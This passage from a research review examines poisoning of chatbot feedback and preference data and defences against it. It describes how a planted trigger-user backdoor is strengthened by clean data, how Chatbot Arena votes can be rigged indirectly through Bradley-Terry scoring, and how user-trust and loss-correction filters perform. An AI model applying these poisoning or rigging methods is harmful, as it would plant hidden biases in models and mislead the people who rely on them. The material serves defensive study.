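A rating also carries less information than a planted document, because it only marks an answer as better or worse, while an attacker who plants a document chooses every word the model learns to predict. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that this makes a rating's effect on the trained model less direct and harder to predict.

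Souly and colleagues also leave open whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a large dataset is safe, but we can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many false ratings would change a chatbot.

### When honest data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can strengthen poisoning. For one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. The model then answered unrelated questions from Michael in a nineteenth-century manner about 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 72%, while it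 stayed low for everyone else.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that, with only the poisoned examples, the model can't tell whether old-fashioned language goes with questions about birds or with Michael. The clean examples rule out the birds, which leaves Michael. This requires clean data that resembles the poisoned data, and unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own. The effect also required enough poisoned examples. When the researchers used 100 instead of 600 with another model, the rate was 7.7%, compared with 77% for the full set.

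All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether ratings would behave the same way. If they did, a group that gave false ratings only to questions with some distinctive feature could benefit from honest ratings of similar questions without that feature. A developer who tested the suspicious ratings on their own might wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that tests with PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and its effect. But in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so an experiment that varies only the share can't show which of the two matters.

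### From the log to the training set

When the training set has a fixed size, a larger log makes the attack harder, even if only the number of false ratings in the training set matters. Attackers control how many false ratings they submit, but their share of the log determines how many are picked for training. Suppose a company has ten million ratings and trains on 100,000 of them, picked at random. On average, only two of an attacker's 200 false ratings would get in. To get 200 in, the attacker would have to submit 20,000.

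Selection that isn't random can instead help an attacker. When the Meta AI team chose training data for its model that predicts hearts, an answer with a heart, sincere or not, was about a hundred times as likely to be included as the average answer. Companies that look for rare kinds of feedback, or balance their data across subjects, may help attackers in a similar way.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

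Researchers have studied coordinated voting most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. A high rank is good publicity for the company that made the model. Arena also sells an evaluation service, which reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but users can identify models by their style. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. They then used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when that model appeared.

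| Change in rank | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because Arena picks the models, and the attacker's target rarely comes up. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 without any defences, mostly for training the software that recognises the target model. Arena already had some defences, and requirements such as logging in make each extra account more expensive.

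Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can avoid most of this waste. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate all its scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the ranking of others. An attacker who wants to move model A past model B can therefore vote for model C when it faces B. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, attackers who used every vote this way raised their model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for those who waited for it to appear. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new votes.

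An attacker may be able to change a ranking without voting falsely. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated visitors who voted sincerely but asked questions only in a language where their preferred model did well. When these visitors asked in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place. Each vote was correct for the question asked, so a search for false votes would find none. The ranking changed because the mix of questions no longer resembled what most visitors ask.

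Fleisig and colleagues also found that, in a dataset of about 100,000 votes, attackers could often move a model up two or three places by controlling fewer than 2% of the votes. The number of votes they needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, 2,000 votes in the smaller dataset would correspond to about 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million.

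This differs from the near-constant number in pretraining because all votes on a leaderboard affect the same few hundred scores. Each honest vote for B offsets a false vote against it, whatever the visitors asked. A reward model has to judge answers on every subject, so an attacker can more easily find one where few honest people have voted. Rigging experiments are therefore good evidence that coordinated voting can take little effort, but they don't show how far the same votes would bias a reward model trained on them.

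### Whether anyone has done it

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of users changing a commercial chatbot's behaviour by coordinating false ratings. Neither Tay's offensive posts nor ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is known to have come from such ratings. The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* and *Best-of-Venom* used open models, and the studies of Arena used past votes to avoid disturbing the real ranking. In a note published with Huang and colleagues' study in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

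The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that attacks are rare. A successful attack would leave polite conversations and ordinary-looking ratings in a private log, and outsiders would see only that the chatbot recommends, say, a particular hotel fairly often.

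## Filtering and down-weighting unreliable users

A company can't tell which polite ratings are false, but it can try to limit the harm they do. The simplest defence is to delete rude messages before training. More elaborate defences involve judging users by how well their ratings agree with everyone else's.

### Toxicity filters

A toxicity filter needs only the text of a conversation, so it works even on anonymous logs. Counts from Zeng and colleagues give a rough idea of what such a filter would remove. Suppose a company deleted all 16,484 user turns that moderation labels flagged for harassment or hate in the English log from that study. By the estimates behind the 0.90% rate, only about 2,200 of the deleted turns (13%) would be aimed at the assistant. Those turns would make up only about 16% of the 13,470 turns of mistreatment estimated for the whole log. The 16% is rough because the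 AI judge used different tests for the 2,200 and the 13,470.

The filter misses so much because jailbreaks often contain no toxic words. It does better on plain abuse. About 3,000 turns in this log are genuine profanity, insults or threats, and the filter would catch at most about three quarters of them.

Changing the filter's strictness doesn't solve the problem. If the company deleted only the turns that the audit's word patterns also flagged, about a third of the deletions would be correct, but they would remove only 8% of the mistreatment. If it deleted every turn with a moderation label, it would lose about 54,700 turns, more than three times as many as before, and much of the extra material would be sexual content.

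Phrase lists can also flag harmless messages. One of the audit's jailbreak patterns matches the phrase "developer mode", so a filter based on it could delete a question about changing a phone setting. About 14% of the jailbreak flags came only from that pattern and two other broad ones.

A toxicity filter also ignores the rating, so it would have left in most of the BlenderBot 3 ratings that reviewers contradicted.

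### Removing repeated prompts

Zeng and colleagues recommend removing duplicates and then screening opening messages, where jailbreaks are most common. Removing exact copies would cut the number of messages that match a jailbreak pattern by about two thirds. Screening only the openings would still mean checking 52% of the user turns in this log. By the audit's rates, this would cover about 59% of the turns that match a pattern and 68% of those with a harassment or hate label. It would miss the insults that build up later in a conversation.

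Removing duplicate prompts reduces how much their ratings count. Suppose 300 people paste the same jailbreak, the chatbot refuses each time, and 240 of them press thumbs down. If the company keeps one copy with one rating picked at random, that rating still has an 80% chance of being false. But it counts only once, so it does much less to teach the reward model that refusals in general are bad.

The same rule also reduces the influence of honest users who ask a popular question. If hundreds of people rate answers to that question and the company keeps only one rating, it can't average the ratings to see what most of them thought.

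### Comparing users with everyone else

To find false labels, Ju and colleagues compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other labels from the same pool. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier learns from 200 messages that about 20 simulated users have labeled safe or unsafe. In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were false. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labeled messages.

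The filtering works as follows:

1. Split the training examples into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and have it predict the missing labels. Repeat this for every part.
3. Compare each user's labels with the predictions.
4. Remove suspicious data and train the final classifier on the rest.

The methods differ in the last step. Per-example removal deletes every label that disagrees with the predicted one. Per-user removal deletes everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. The combined method deletes the worst users entirely and then deletes the remaining users' disputed labels.

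A hypothetical example shows why it helps to consider all of a user's labels together. Suppose the predicted labels are right 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and each user labels ten messages. Removing every label that disagrees with its prediction would delete 75% of the false labels, but also 25% of the correct ones. A troll with eight false labels would disagree with the predictions 6.5 times on average, and an honest user 2.5 times. Removing every user with more than five disagreements would therefore remove about 77% of the trolls and only 2% of the honest users.

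The table shows the final classifier's error rate in three of the tests. The last column shows the test in which the trolls submitted only subtle unsafe messages, without obvious bad words, and marked them all as safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Half trolls, 80% of labels wrong | Half trolls, subtle unsafe text marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 31% |
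| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method performed almost as well as perfect removal. It found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it removed was not troll data. Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal. Ju and colleagues think it was too severe, since even these trolls label one message in five correctly.

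Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that scores each label by a weighted average of how well it fits the predictions and how well the same user's other labels fit. Its error rate was 15% with ordinary trolls, and it was the only user-based method that did no harm when there were no trolls.

### Why the filters failed on subtle unsafe text

When the trolls marked subtle unsafe messages as safe, training without any filter led to an error rate of 21%. Of the five filters that removed or reversed labels based on disagreement, four had error rates between 28% and 31%, and the fifth, per-user removal, reached 38%. A sixth method, which keeps all the examples but blends their labels with the model's own predictions, also had an error rate of 21%.

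Ju and colleagues' partial explanation is that the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this subtle kind, because honest users had submitted only ordinary ones. A model trained on the pool therefore learned that subtle unsafe text was safe, so its predictions agreed with the trolls' labels. Per-example removal found only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the examples it deleted were not from trolls. Honest users supplied only about ten unsafe labels in the training set, so losing even a few could do serious damage.

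Per-user removal doesn't fit this explanation. It removed 63% of the trolls' examples and no one else's, yet it had the highest error rate. One possible reason is that trolls had also labelled part of the small validation set that the researchers used to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training.

A coordinated campaign like the hypothetical one for a hotel could defeat these filters in the same way. A model trained on the ratings would learn the campaign's preferences, and the filter might then treat the hotel's few honest critics as unreliable.

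### Results on BlenderBot 3's real ratings

Ju and colleagues also tested the softer method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It detected the troll-like messages better than a filter that assessed each message separately. But the test measured only how well the method detected bad messages, and the data contained no ratings by those users that could be true or false.

Xu and colleagues later applied per-user removal to real thumbs ratings. They trained one reward model on all the ratings and another on the ratings left after removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions. They tested both on replies that three paid annotators had judged unanimously.

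| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Annotators' ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Annotators' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Annotators' ratings improved it much more, although there were only about 23,000 of them, compared with 94,000 from users. Adding the filtered user ratings to the annotators' ratings slightly improved judgments of quality but lowered accuracy on safety by 2.8 points. Evidently, something the filter did not remove still made the user ratings misleading about safety. Part of the reason may be that people honestly differ in what they find acceptable.

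### Several raters for the same answer

If several people rate the same answer, a company can study their disagreements without training a language model. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on five answers and Carl gives the opposite rating each time. Once we know which side is right, Carl's ratings are as informative as theirs.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) applied this idea with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts items into hidden groups. The method estimates how likely each user is to call a message safe in each of two groups, then assigns every message to its more probable group. The ratings can't show which group is safe, so Ilagan assumes it is the larger one, since a decent chatbot should write safe messages more than half the time.

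In the experiments, five of 50 simulated users rated each of 200 messages. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, a case in which a majority vote would nearly always be wrong. The method did badly when 90% of the users were trolls who labelled mostly at random, because each message had an average of only 0.5 honest raters and the trolls' labels had no consistent pattern for the method to use.

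This method can work even when most users are dishonest because it relies on the assumption that most messages in a batch are safe. If most are unsafe, it mistakes each of the two groups for the other. A chatbot company would also have to show people's conversations to other users for rating, which Ilagan notes could raise privacy concerns.

### Learning how much to trust each rater

Other methods add a trust value to the Bradley-Terry formula and learn it together with the rewards. The loss for one comparison becomes

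−log sigmoid(t × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

where t is the trust in the person who made it. Suppose one answer scores 1 point higher than another. With t = 1, the model expects the rater to pick the better answer 73% of the time. With t = 0, it expects a coin toss and learns nothing from the choice. With t = −1, it expects the better answer only 27% of the time, so a vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

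*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alternates between estimating each item's reward and each rater's trust value. A rater's trust value is positive if the items they chose have a higher total reward than the items they rejected. In experiments on real and synthetic comparisons, the method beat earlier ones, with large gains when many raters chose at random. But it learns one reward for each item on a fixed list, so it suits a chatbot leaderboard better than a live service, where almost every answer is new.

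Hosseini and colleagues use the same formula with a neural network, which can score new cases. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything, so the first training step works like a majority vote. The method learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one adversary, but learned the reverse in every run with one reliable rater and three adversaries. Across the mixtures of ten raters they tried, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries.

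The method's success depended heavily on the initial rewards. When these were large and random, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, because it learned to treat as reliable whichever raters happened to agree with them.

In one robot-control task with an adversary among four simulated raters, the trained robot succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the next best method. The adversary reversed its preferences on every kind of comparison. When it reversed only some of its choices, the method usually gave it a trust value near or slightly above zero. This work includes no similar test on chatbots.

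### Losses that allow for false labels

If a company knows what share e of its labels are reversed, it can correct the loss directly. A 2024 method called rDPO does this for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(as labelled) − e × loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given, but it assumes that errors are equally common everywhere. In the invented service, 1% of all ratings were false, but 67% of the ratings of justified refusals were, so setting e to 1% would hardly change what the reward model learned about refusals.

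Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the errors during training instead. Let p be the model's current probability that the chosen answer really is better, and h the estimated reliability of the rater. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)]

and the loss is

−[w × log(p) + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

This loss pulls p towards w, whereas ordinary training pulls it towards 1 whoever supplied the label. Suppose p is 0.2, meaning the model assigns a 20% chance that the rater's choice is right. If the rater's reliability is 95%, w is 0.83, so training raises p a lot. If the reliability is 60%, w is 0.27 and p hardly changes. After each round, the method sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels.

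Cao and colleagues applied this method to DPO and three related methods, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also prove that the method can recover each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. If the model starts out preferring answers that comply with dangerous requests, the method will treat correct votes for refusing as likely mistakes.

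### Correcting for who reacts

Another kind of error arises because some satisfied users never react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* introduces a method, ImplicitRM, for signals such as copying an answer. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that kind of answer. If y is the chance that they like it and a is the chance that they would act, the probability that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

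y × (1 − a) / (1 − y × a)

Suppose people like 80% of both factual answers and casual chat replies. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat replies they like, an uncopied factual answer has a 29% chance of being good, while an uncopied chat reply has a 79% chance. ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate y and another to estimate a, then uses these probabilities instead of a simple good or bad label.

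On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety ratings, this raised R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained, to 0.79, from 0.55 for a model that treated every missing reaction as a dislike. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the improved rewards also scored higher on a test of harmful requests, 0.93 compared with 0.84.

The researchers simulated the reactions from existing labels. ImplicitRM treats every positive reaction as honest, so if someone copies instructions obtained with a jailbreak, the method counts this as certain proof of a good answer. It therefore corrects for people who stay silent but not for people who reward the wrong answers.

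### What these methods need to know about users

The table shows what a company would need in order to use each method.

| Method | User identifiers | Overlap between raters | What has to be honest or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyMix's user-based filters | Yes | Ratings of similar messages | Most labels on each kind of message |
| Ilagan's latent class analysis | Yes | Several ratings of the same message | Raters must be consistent, and most messages must be safe |
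| Hosseini and colleagues' trust values | Yes | Comparisons similar enough for one model to learn from all of them | More reliable raters than adversaries |
| Cao and colleagues' reliability estimates | Yes | Comparisons similar enough for one model to learn from all of them | The model's own judgments, for the most part |
| ImplicitRM | No | None | Every positive reaction |

User identifiers are often missing. Anthropic, for example, removes the link to a user's identity before it uses the conversation behind a thumbs rating. Companies can give each user a random code instead, but the code has to stay the same across conversations, and a user can get a clean record by opening a new account.

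Even when ratings can be linked to users, most people leave too few to show whether they are reliable. SafetyMix's simulated users labelled about ten messages each, Ilagan's labelled about 20, and the raters in Hosseini and colleagues' main simulations made 256 comparisons each. In BlenderBot 3's data, conversations that had any ratings had only about two. A cautious method has to treat users with so few ratings much like users with no rating history.

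Users who are honest about most things are a bigger problem, because all of the trust methods above give each person a single value. Suppose someone leaves 95 honest ratings on recipes and travel and five false ones on refusals. Their reliability is accurately 95%, which in the earlier example led the model to give a doubtful vote substantial weight. The user's good record therefore makes the five false ratings more influential. Hosseini and colleagues suggest trust that varies by subject as future research. Peng and colleagues' correction in WildReward avoids this problem because it checks complaints about refusals regardless of who made them.

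There are also limits to what anyone can infer from behaviour alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then sees 90% success and behaves exactly like an accurate observer of an option that succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them.

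Biechy and colleagues show that an outsider can identify some biases by intervening, for instance by making an option fail several times and watching whether the user gives up on it. Crowdsourcing platforms similarly test workers on questions with known answers. A chatbot company could occasionally ask users to compare two answers whose quality it already knows. These checks would expose careless raters, but someone who lies only about one hotel would pass them.

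### The cost of excluding people

Filters also remove useful complaints. Zeng and colleagues found a link between apologies and later hostility even in conversations with no sign of a jailbreak, so some of those users were probably angry because the chatbot had failed them. If a company deletes their messages, it loses reports of the failures that annoyed people most. In BlenderBot 3's data, dropping the adversarial conversations would have removed about 25,000 ratings, and reviewers' judgments suggest about two thirds of them were right.

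Toxicity detectors also misclassify messages from some groups of users more often than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A company that filtered its feedback with such a classifier would discard a larger share of the feedback from people who write in that dialect. Removing a user entirely after a few flags would make this worse, because one person's ordinary vocabulary can trigger the detector repeatedly.

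Methods based on agreement don't need the text, but they can exclude minorities along with trolls. Suppose most users like answers with tables, but a small group who use screen readers find them hard to follow. Their ratings will keep differing from the predicted ones. A per-user filter can't distinguish them from trolls, and a method with negative trust values might treat their complaints about tables as support for more tables.

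### What BlenderBot 3x learned from difficult users

A chatbot also needs practice with hostile users. Xu and colleagues kept adversarial conversations in the data for BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. They used a reward model, trained mostly on annotators' ratings and safety datasets, to label the replies rather than relying on those users' judgments. The chatbot then learned to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones.

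To find out what made the chatbot safer, the researchers trained several 3-billion-parameter versions and tested them on real conversations at four levels of difficulty. The live site's classifier had flagged no messages in the easiest conversations and at least 5% of messages in the hardest. The last column shows the reward model's score for the overall quality of the replies.

| Training | Safe replies, easiest | Safe replies, hardest | Reward model score |
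|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad replies, as labelled by the reward model | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same as the second row, plus one stock safe reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus varied safe replies and examples of when not to use them | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

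Training on the reward model's labels improved the replies overall but made them less safe in the hardest conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some replies it labelled good were unsafe. Adding unsafe replies as bad examples taught the chatbot what not to say without giving it an alternative, and its replies often became incoherent.

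The versions that worked paired hostile conversations with a safe reply, such as a suggestion to change the subject. When trained on only one stock reply, the chatbot used it far too often. The researchers solved this by varying the wording and marking the reply as wrong in harmless conversations. The chatbot could learn when to use the safe reply only because the researchers had kept both hostile and harmless conversations.

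The 99.6% probably overstates the improvement, because the classifier that graded the replies had also picked out the unsafe ones for training. Changing the subject also stops the chatbot from trading insults but doesn't help someone who is swearing because a spreadsheet formula has failed twice.

To train the full, 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. Paid reviewers judged 94.4% of the model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The reviewers saw only replies to safe conversations, so the test measured how the full model responds to ordinary users.
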